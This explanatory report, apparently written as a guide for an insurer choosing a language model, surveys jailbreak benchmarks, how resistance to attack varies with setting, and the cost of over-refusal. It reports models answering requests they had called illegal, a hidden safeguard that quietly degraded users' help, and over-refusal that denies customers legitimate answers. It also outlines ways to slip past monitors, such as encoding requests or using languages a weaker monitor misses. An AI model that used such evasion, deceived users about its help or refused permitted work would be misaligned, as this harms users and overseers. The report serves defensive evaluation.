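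The model's developer seemed to matter more than its capability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models, at 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Capability may have helped there, or Anthropic may have put more safety work into its most capable model.

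Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict the Institute in *Safetywashing*, where they found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. They combined ordinary test results into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report better "safety" by releasing a more capable model.

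The two findings are compatible because safety benchmarks measure different things. Avoiding a misconception mostly takes knowledge, while resisting a jailbreak also takes a trained tendency to refuse. A model capable enough to understand a disguised request can use that understanding to answer it. When Ren and colleagues looked at jailbreak tests separately, they found low correlations with capability, defined as those below 40%. The Institute's R² corresponds to a correlation of about 31%, which is also below that threshold.

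A more capable model can even make a system easier to attack. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who writes in a language or code that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't. If a developer upgrades the main model but not the monitor, more such languages and codes may get through.

### What the developer invests

The Institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into its defences. Its best-known evidence is the rise Davies reported in the time needed to jailbreak a model, from 10 minutes to seven hours. A publicly known jailbreak worked on 98% of requests for help with biological misuse on the earlier model, but the expert had to develop a new one for the later model, and it worked on 89%.

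This comparison covers two unnamed models and one heavily defended subject, and the times depend on the attacker. The Institute also found large gaps between models of about the same age. A universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 30 minutes on one provider's recent model and about five hours on another's, a difference that six months of general progress can't explain.

By 2026 the gap had widened. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert would need weeks to jailbreak OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Timm and colleagues attribute these models' resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic added its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained to recognise dangerous content, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

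None of this evidence cleanly separates the effects of filters from those of training. Companies that spend heavily on filters probably spend heavily on refusal training too, and outside testers can't switch off a provider's filters to test the model alone. There is good evidence that sustained investment improves resistance to jailbreaks, but less evidence about which part of that investment helps most.

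### Monitors around the model

A jailbreak has to get past the model's own refusal training and any filters on messages and replies. An input filter works best if it reads the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns. Developers can also monitor the model as it produces a reply. One kind of monitor reads the reasoning the model writes before its answer, and another is a small classifier that checks the numbers the model computes as it writes for signs of harmful content.

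Different monitors catch different attacks. If a user encodes a request, an input filter may not recognise it, and if the user also asks for an encoded answer, an output filter may miss that too. But the model often works through the request in plain language first, where a reasoning monitor can read it. Gleave says that even when his team has jailbroken a model, "it's really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing". If he could have only one layer of defence, he would make the model reason before answering and monitor the full transcript. Next, he would train the model to reason about whether to refuse.

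Extra layers of defense help less when they fail on the same attacks. Suppose a model's refusal training fails on 20% of attacks, and an input filter and an output filter each miss 10%. If these failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2% of attacks succeed. If the attacks that get past one filter also get past the other filter and the refusal training, as many as 10% succeed, and the second filter adds no protection. Gleave has this concern about monitors that read a model's internal signals. These monitors take little compute, but they depend on the same internal calculations as the model's refusals, so an attack that distorts those calculations may defeat both.

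Monitors also explain why a model can resist well on one subject and poorly on another. Davies's team took five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted attacks on biology far better than attacks on chemistry or explosives. Gleave says this is partly because companies started with biology, and partly because harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones there. In chemistry, international treaties already list the weapons by name, and the sensitive part, manufacturing, overlaps with ordinary industry.

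Providers don't build these monitors to enforce the insurer's own rules, but the insurer can copy the design and add its own check on replies and database look-ups.

Experts disagree about how much protection layering can provide. After a decade of arguing that attackers had the advantage, Gleave now thinks defenders can win when the attacker needs long, detailed help, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods, and said in late 2025 that the field was a long way from solving the problem. Gleave's argument is persuasive for weapons instructions but less so for the insurer, because a model can promise payment in one sentence.

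### When anyone can download the weights

A downloaded model doesn't come with the provider's monitors, which run on the provider's own computers. Whoever runs the model can also undo its safety training by training it further, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

The Institute's experts needed 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one. But they needed only 30 minutes for the weaker of the two closed providers. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

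Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), which reviews the options, calls this work promising but not yet robust. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have defeated leading versions by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models, and the Institute sees early evidence that it can work. But the *Framework* warns that a capable model may be able to use the missing knowledge if an attacker supplies it in the prompt.

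*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. This supports Blue41's argument that someone who wants help with a weapon has easier options than an insurer's chatbot.

The insurer's customers can't alter a model on its servers. Dziemian and colleagues' contest is a better guide to what those customers could do, because contestants could attack only through the content the models read. The researchers later ran a collection of successful attacks from the contest on every model. Open-weight models were generally weaker. For example, 53% of the attacks worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL, compared with 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, which is closed. But 51% worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, which is also closed. An insurer considering an open-weight model should add its own filters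 before comparing it with closed models.

### Newer is not always safer

In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology, where the expert found ten universal jailbreaks for the older model and none for the newer one. In chemistry, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Both models ran at high reasoning effort. Grok 4.5 had a higher limit on reply length, but Timm and colleagues saw signs that replies were cut short in fewer than 0.1% of cases, so the different limits probably don't explain the result.

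The pattern would make sense if the developer had strengthened only its biology defences, although the test can't confirm this. Across companies, a model's age was also a poor guide to its resistance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each a generation behind its company's latest model at the time, had no universal jailbreaks in the same tests, so both did better than the newer Grok 4.5.

Newer models often resist jailbreaks better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. However, the comparison favours the newer model, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. A fair test of an upgrade needs some attacks written for the new version.

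### Predicting resistance without a full test

A buyer with thirty candidates can't run a full red-team exercise on each. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to predict a model's attack success rate from a handful of its replies. They used 79 models and 2,622 test requests, nearly all of them attacks. The method has four steps:

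1. Send the new model a few of the requests, and collect replies to the same requests from models with known success rates.
2. Convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Measure how far apart the models' replies are, and place the models on a map where similar ones are close together.
4. Estimate the new model's success rate from its position on the map, and blend this with the rate on the few requests just sent.

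If μ and μ′ are the tables of numbers for two models' average replies to m requests, the distance between the models is

D = ‖μ − μ′‖ ÷ √m,

which is the ordinary straight-line distance, scaled so that sending more requests doesn't by itself push models apart.

Helm and colleagues tested how well this method identifies the most vulnerable quarter of models. On their score, 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.25. The method scored 0.84 with 10 requests and 0.94 with 50. With five or more requests, it also predicted a model's success rate better than the average for the provider's other models did. Even harmless requests helped predict vulnerability, which suggests that vulnerability depends partly on how a model behaves in general.

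The method is more useful for dropping bad candidates than for choosing among good ones. With five requests, the most accurate variant was still off by about 11 percentage points on average, far too much to distinguish a model that fails 4% of the time from one that fails 8%. With 50, the map was hardly more accurate than counting how many of those attacks worked, so a buyer who can run 50 attacks can mostly do without it.

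The predictions also concern a fairly easy test. Every attack was a single static message, and many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. One of the two judges counted almost any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The other, based on a language model, produced a similar ranking, but neither result measures how well a model resists an attacker who adapts to its replies.

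Helm and colleagues also tested Google's small Gemma 3 4B with 100 system prompts, and its attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. Even a perfect prediction for a model without a system prompt could therefore be badly wrong for the assistant the insurer builds from it. The insurer could use a few dozen attacks to shorten its list of models, but should write its system prompt before testing the remaining ones.

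## Why the ranking changes with the setting

Many leaderboards are based on attacks in a single setting, often in English, with one message per attack and no system prompt. The insurer's customers will hold conversations, some perhaps in Spanish, with an assistant whose role and tone are set by the insurer's system prompt. A buyer who picks a leaderboard's top model assumes that the models would rank the same in the insurer's setting.

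Whether it would be depends on how the change of setting affects each model. Statisticians often work with the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and split it into three parts:

log-odds = a + b + c.

Here a depends only on the model, b depends only on the setting, and c depends on the particular combination of the two. A setting that makes attacks easier on every model raises b, which doesn't change the order. Two models swap places only if their difference in c outweighs their difference in a. A small difference in how the setting affects them can therefore be enough to swap models with similar scores, but models far apart swap only if it affects them very differently.

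### Plain requests and attacks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) again compared replies to plain and disguised requests, this time from eight open-weight models. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on disguised ones. The three smallest models became about 21 percentage points less safe when requests were disguised, which implies that the five larger ones hardly changed on average. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones.

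A model can therefore do worse than another on plain requests but better under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Confused models or a mistaken judge could also produce this pattern. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that its safety ranking changed similarly when the testers added jailbreaks. Meta's Llama models looked robust against direct requests but did far worse under attack. Attacks on the Claude models sometimes succeeded less often than direct requests.

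A model that recognises jailbreaks by how they look would protect the insurer against tricks copied from a forum, but it might be much less effective against a customer who tells a plausible story about a burst pipe.

### The length of the conversation

Cisco tested 15 closed models in two ways and published the results in May 2026. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in all. Cisco also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could reword a refused request, take on a persona or escalate gradually. The table shows the attack success rates for seven of the configurations:

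| Configuration | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning look equally weak on single prompts, but in conversation Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. On single prompts, GPT-5.4 looks as strong as Anthropic's five Claude models, whose rates ranged from 2.19% to 3.64%. In conversation it did worse than all five, and worse than its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, which both had rates of about 12%.

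Conversations can expose weaknesses that single messages don't. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that prompts which look harmless on their own can jailbreak a model when an attacker sends them in sequence. But an attacker in a conversation also gets more tries, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that the extra tries alone may explain why one multi-turn method beats another. Cisco's two tests also used different prompts, so the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4 may not be due entirely to conversation length. Comparing models within each column is safer.

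The fall in the rates for all three Nova models is harder to explain. Cisco chose its prompts partly because they had high success rates, so the single prompts may have included techniques that work particularly well on Nova. If so, a different set of single prompts would produce a smaller fall.

The type of conversation mattered less on average than the model. Across the 15 models, attack success rates ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo, which escalates gradually, to 29.89% for role-play. Within each of the five types that Cisco analysed, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

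Cisco warns against reading too much into its figures. It tested bare models, without a deployer's system prompt or filters, and its curated prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. Most results for one model in one category of harm rest on five attacks, so one success moves the rate by 20 points. The overall rates are more precise. If Cisco divided the multi-turn attacks evenly among the models, each faced about 466, which gives margins of error of roughly two to five points. Those margins are small enough to distinguish Nova 2 Lite's rate from Grok's but not from Claude Opus 4.5's. The true margins are probably wider, because Cisco made several attacks in each conversation and their outcomes are unlikely to be independent.

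### The reasoning setting

Cisco's table lists the same Grok model twice, with reasoning off and with it on. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn attack success rate by about half, from 88.30% to 43.47%, which moved Grok from worse than Gemini 3 Pro to much better.

More reasoning also made OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b reply safely more often in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). The test scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so the model had to piece them together. It replied safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

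Other models became easier to jailbreak when they reasoned first. Yang (2025) tested nine models in *The Cost of Thinking* and nearly always found this effect. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, an attack that automatically evolves its disguises succeeded 22.9% of the time without reasoning and 40.2% with it. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also reports that reasoning reduced that model's safe replies from 75.6% to 52.0%.

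In Yang's transcripts, the models often noted that a request was illegal and then answered it anyway "for educational purposes". Yang's judges seem to have read the reasoning as well as the final answer, so some of the extra successful jailbreaks may be in text that a commercial product would hide from the user.

The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that reasoning helps when the developer has trained the model to use it to decide whether to refuse. Most of Yang's models were small, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so Cisco's result is probably the better guide to a leading commercial model. But only one pair of Cisco's configurations differs solely in reasoning. The insurer should run its attacks at the reasoning level it plans to pay for.

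### The role and tone the deployer sets

A deployer's system prompt often gives the assistant a personality, such as warm, brisk or painstaking. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues tested whether this affects how well jailbreaks work. They prepared attacks on seven open-weight models in their default state. They then gave each model one of five personality descriptions, which were based on the Big Five traits from psychology and unrelated to safety, and sent the same attacks again.

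In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. That count overstates the problem, because the highest of five results will often beat the default by chance. The main test used 50 harmful requests, and for some models the increase amounted to only one or two of them. But some changes were far too large to be chance. The table gives the success rates of one attack on two sizes of Llama 2:

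| Personality | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2% | 14% |
| Conscientious | 58% | 14% |
| Neurotic | 44% | 22% |
| Extraverted | 16% | 18% |
| Open to experience | 14% | 38% |
| Agreeable | 10% | 6% |

The smaller model is safer by default but much less safe when its system prompt describes it as conscientious, a quality an insurer might well ask for. No personality was safest in every case. The conscientious description added 56 points for this attack but none for another attack on the same model.

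Everyday roles had similar effects. Park and colleagues gave the larger model 15 role prompts that users had shared online. The attack's success rate rose from 14% to 64% when the model acted as a philosophy tutor, and fell to 4% when it acted as a performance engineer.

The role seems to change how close the model is to refusing before it starts writing. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the larger model's internal numbers just before each reply, and it predicted very accurately which attacks would succeed. Among the default state and the five personalities, those nearer the "success" end of the classifier's scale had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the shared role prompts. These results don't prove that the shift in the internal numbers causes the jailbreaks.

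Even rewording a personality description can change how often attacks succeed. The original agreeable description gave a success rate of 6%, below the default of 14%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. The insurer should therefore repeat its attacks whenever somebody edits the system prompt, even if the edit only concerns tone. Plain harmful requests wouldn't reveal a change, because the models refused all of them under every personality.

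Park and colleagues also propose a score for how stable a model is across system prompts:

stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the attack success rates).

Attacks on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both succeed about 90% of the time by default, yet Llama 3 scores 0.88 and Llama 3.1 only 0.62. Llama 3.1 scores badly because some personalities made it safer, in one case cutting the attack success rate to 38%. The highest attack success rate among the prompts a buyer might use is a better guide to risk than this score.

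All seven of these models are small and old. System prompts also affect newer models, though to very different degrees. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a harmless librarian persona stopped Claude Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases but had almost no effect on GPT-5.5. A persona can also help a model resist jailbreaks. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), telling a model to act as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate on a public set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%.

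### System prompts for assistants with tools

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six commercially available models as agents in February 2026. They gave the models simulated tools that returned personal data, and attack scenarios in six regulated areas of business. The system prompt was neutral, told the model to check that each action was authorised, or encouraged it to use tools freely. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden tool call, so higher is safer:

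| Model | Neutral | Check authorisation | Use tools freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 ranks second when the prompt tells it to check authorisation, but fifth when the prompt encourages tool use. DeepSeek ranks last with the first prompt and second with the other, mainly because it made fewer tool calls of any kind when encouraged to use tools. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain this.

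Claude leads under all three prompts, but under the neutral one it used no tools in 74% of runs. Each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24% of the runs where it called at least one tool. Claude's lead therefore comes mostly from declining to use tools. The insurer would need to check that Claude still looks up a customer's own claim when she asks.

Ranking models by their written refusals would predict these results poorly. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 79% of the runs in which it refused in its final reply, compared with 7% for Claude.

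The ranking also changed with the area of business. Under the neutral prompt, GLM-4.7 was safer than GPT-5.2 in the pharmaceutical scenarios (29% against 16%) but less safe in the financial ones (9% against 26%). Each area had only seven attack scenarios, so a different seven might have produced a different ranking.

### Language and medium

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) compared four models in US English and Mexican Spanish. They used 363 attack scenarios, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. Professional translators produced the Spanish versions, and nine native speakers of each language rated the replies. An attack counted as successful for each rater who found the reply at least mildly harmful.

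| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |

Mistral's Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, but Alibaba's Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish, where Claude's lead over GPT-5 disappeared. More lenient Spanish-speaking raters could have lowered every model's rate but would not have reversed the order, because the same people rated all four models.

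Role-play and other verbal tricks worked less well in Spanish, while harmful images worked better. Ford and colleagues attribute this to safety training that relies on English feedback. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and one might expect such training to leave models weaker against verbal tricks in Spanish. The translated attacks may have been less persuasive, and Ford and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule this out.

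The choice of scenario explained more of the variation in the results than the choice of language model did. In the statistical model, a scenario one standard deviation easier than average multiplies the odds of success by about 5.7, enough to raise a 15% success rate to about 50%. This doesn't by itself change the ranking, because an easier scenario raises the odds for every language model.

Languages with less training data can produce bigger reversals. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages. One attack got unsafe replies from GPT-4o on 5% of requests in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 44% and 13%. A second set of requests gave the same reversal. Both models are now old. The researchers also used an attack prompt optimised for GPT-4o, which may make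 the comparison unfair to that model but would not explain why the order depends on the language.

Atil and colleagues also found that attacks changed which languages were safest. Across the six models, English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe against an attack that rewrites requests as logical formulas. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest under both attacks. This may be because a model needs to know a language well to follow a complicated trick in it.

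Tests in less common languages also need a judge that works in those languages. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report that attacks in such languages had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge looked for keywords and 2.7% when a language model scored the replies. The insurer should have fluent speakers check a sample of verdicts in every language it offers.

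### The task

Models also refuse less readily in some tasks than in others. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, sent harmful prompts for four tasks to three models that are now old. The table shows how often each model answered:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing code | 12% | 8% | 39.2% |
| Translation | 91.8% | 14.3% | 29.4% |
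| Classification | 51.8% | 23.2% | 80.4% |

A test limited to written text would have shown no difference between the three models. GPT-4o mini was the weakest at refusing harmful translation requests, while Llama was the weakest at refusing harmful code and classification requests.

The problem persisted in 2026. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine ordinary tasks, such as summarising or polishing a text, using 1,357 harmful passages. Translation produced harmful replies most often, for 51.2% of the passages on average. The models differed widely. For each passage, Llama 3 gave harmful replies in an average of 0.2 of the nine tasks, while Qwen3 did so in 3.9.

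Chu and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful tasks, so a model may miss harmful content inside a harmless task. Telling the models to check the content first substantially reduced harmful replies. Separate filters were easier to evade, because placing the harmful passage in a longer harmless text made all four filters tested less likely to detect it.

Translating a threat isn't always a failure, however. A claims handler who receives an abusive letter in Polish from a policyholder already has the harmful text and needs to know what it says. The insurer should worry more about tasks in which the model adds something new, such as turning a customer's rough notes into a convincing false invoice.

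### When a leaderboard's order carries over

Large leads are the most likely to hold when the setting changes, and small leads are weak evidence about any other setting. Claude models were among the most resistant in Cisco's conversations, under all three system prompts that Cartagena and Teixeira used, and in both languages that Ford and colleagues tested. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 did far worse than GPT-4o in Turkish.

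The insurer chooses the reasoning level, system prompt and tools, so it only needs results for the combination it will deploy. But customers choose the language, conversation length and uploads, and an attacker will choose whatever works best.

Suppose attacks on model A succeed 5% of the time in English and 12% in Spanish, while the figures for model B are 8% and 9%. If 30% of customers write in Spanish, the averages weighted by traffic are 7.1% for A and 8.3% for B, so A looks safer. But a fraudster who discovers the difference will write to A in Spanish and succeed 12% of the time, compared with at most 9% against B. The weighted average is therefore a better basis for ranking models when the concern is careless or casual misuse, and the success rate in the worst setting is better when the concern is a persistent attacker.

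The insurer can still use a leaderboard to drop models that do very badly in a setting close to its own. It should then rerun these tests on the models that remain:

- The full set of attacks, with the system prompt, reasoning level and tools it plans to deploy.
- The same goals as single messages and as conversations, with the same number of tries for every model.
- Attacks in each language it supports, written by native speakers where possible.
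- Attacks through each kind of file that customers can upload.
- Attacks hidden in the assistant's real tasks, such as summarising a repair bill.

Some combinations of conditions need their own test. In Ford and colleagues' study, the effect of adding an image depended on the language, so testing Spanish messages without images and English messages with images could miss a weakness to Spanish messages with images. The insurer can avoid some tests by limiting what customers can do. For example, if it ends every conversation after 20 messages, it doesn't need to test longer ones.

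## Fidelity: what legitimate users lose

An assistant can pass every attack test and still serve the insurer's customers badly. A policyholder who asks about a burst pipe might get a refusal, or a reply so cautious that she has to phone anyway. Safeguards can reduce fidelity in several ways:

| Loss | Example at the insurer | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that" when a customer asks how burglars open patio doors | Count refusals and blocked messages |
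| Vagueness | "Cover depends on many factors" when the policy plainly covers the pipe | Check the reply for the facts it should contain |
| Dropped instruction | A summary of a claim that leaves out the deadline the customer asked for | Check each instruction separately |
| Weaker model | A fallback model answers, and misreads a complicated exclusion | Log which model answered, and compare quality |

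Most published tests of over-refusal count only refusals. Suppose the insurer grades replies to harmless requests from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.90 with the safeguards off. With them on, the model refuses 2% of requests, which score 0. Another 10% get vaguer or incomplete replies that score 0.60, a weaker model answers 3% at 0.80, and the rest stay the same. The average falls to

0.02 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.849,

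a loss of 5.7% of the original quality. Refusals cause only about a third of that loss, and vague or incomplete replies cause more than half.

Caution is sometimes part of a good answer. If a customer hasn't said which policy she holds, the assistant should point that out before telling her what is covered. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports a test in which NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time when it reasoned first and 37% when it didn't. A grader has to decide whether the customer needs the information in a caveat, because counting caveats would penalise the better replies.

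### When a weaker model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply. Anthropic says that it tells users whenever this happens, that it happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that a reply from Opus 4.8 is far better than an outright refusal.

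The 5% is an average over all users, and some lose much more. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biology lab may seldom have received an answer from the model it had selected. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer were going to the weaker model within a day of the launch. The clinic would have reason to worry about this. So would the security-testing company, because its main work is exploiting software flaws, which the cyber classifiers cover. The insurer would probably notice little.

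Telling the user about a handover is useful only if the notice reaches the right person. The insurer's customers see the insurer's website, so they will get the notice only if the insurer's software passes it on.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. For requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, it would make Claude's help less effective without telling the user or switching to another model, according to Anthropic's system card (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Anthropic soon apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

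A hidden reduction in quality is very hard for a customer to discover because there are no refusals to count or model changes to log. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a one in four chance of including an affected request. A grader would then have to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been.

Handovers also make the published rankings harder to interpret, because a score for "Fable 5" may come from two models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* addresses this by labelling the configuration "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)".

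### Why a model that refuses everything looks safe

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an attack success rate of zero, so it would rank first on any test made up only of harmful requests.

Adding harmless requests to a test helps, but the choice of requests matters. If the harmful ones concern bombs and the harmless ones concern gardening, a filter that blocks the word "bomb" gets a perfect score, even though it would also block a chemistry teacher's legitimate question about bombs. Testers therefore write harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, so that a model has to respond to what the user wants rather than to the subject or vocabulary.

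One simple measure of how well a model tells them apart is

discrimination = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

A model that refuses everything scores 100 − 100 = 0. A model that answers everything also scores 0, and one that refuses at random scores 0 on average. To score well, a model must treat the two kinds of request differently.

XSTest, an earlier test of this type, contains 450 requests. Some only sound dangerous, and the test pairs these with unsafe lookalikes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from one another, but models still often refuse harder requests that are safe.

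### FORTRESS and its harmless twins

The public set of *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 attacks, each paired with a similar harmless request written by the same experienced red-teamer. The pairs cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities, including fraud. In one pair, the harmless request is for an account of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston, and the attack is a request for the story in a modern setting, with details of how the robbers defeat today's security systems.

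The red-teamers tested their tactics on models from several developers, because attacks developed against only one company's models would make that company look worse than its rivals. They developed about a fifth of the attacks on models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest on other developers' models.

Each attack has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful reply would contain. Three language models answer the questions, and a "yes" needs a majority. If two of five answers are "yes", the reply gets a risk score of 40. The average risk score is the mean over all the attacks, not the attack success rate. A score of 15 could mean that 15% of the attacks worked completely, or that every reply contained a little of the harmful content. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless twins that the model refuses.

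The first results, from models that are now old, showed very different compromises:

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.1 | Under 1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest of these four but refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Choosing o1 instead would have added about 8 points of risk and removed three-quarters of those refusals. Many buyers would have accepted that tradeoff, but a ranking by risk alone would not have shown them the option.

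Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private attacks to the public ones, now includes models from late 2026. The table sets some of its scores beside Scale AI's own result for a version of Nemotron with extra safety training:

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 13.4 | Not listed |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14.2 | Not listed |
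| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, extra training | 15.3 | 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 15.6 | Not listed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18.7 | Not listed |

Scale AI gives margins of error of one to two points for the newest models, so Astra, Neon and Fable 5.2 are too close to rank with confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the top row, matches the best models of two years later on risk, but anyone who deployed it for its risk score would find that it refuses a fifth of the harmless twin prompts. The newer models may have reached similar risk scores with far fewer refusals, but the leaderboard lists over-refusal scores only for older models.

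The scoring also favors providers with strict filters. An attack gets a risk score of zero if the provider's filter blocks it before it reaches the model, and Scale AI doesn't count a blocked harmless twin as a refusal. A filter that blocked every message would therefore earn a perfect score on both measures, even though customers would get no answers. The insurer should count blocked messages as refusals in its own tests.

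Vague replies to harmless requests also go undetected, because a small model checks only whether each reply is a refusal. The judges look for specific content only in replies to attacks, so a model that answered everything in generalities would look both safe and helpful. So would a model that passed the harmless version of every attack to a weaker model.

The subjects tested don't fit some buyers' needs. Knight and colleagues left out offensive hacking because they couldn't cleanly separate legitimate from illegitimate uses, so the security company learns nothing about its main work. The insurer's customers will rarely ask about terrorism, but the requests about fraud and scams are closer to what the insurer might see.

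### Safety gains with and without extra refusals

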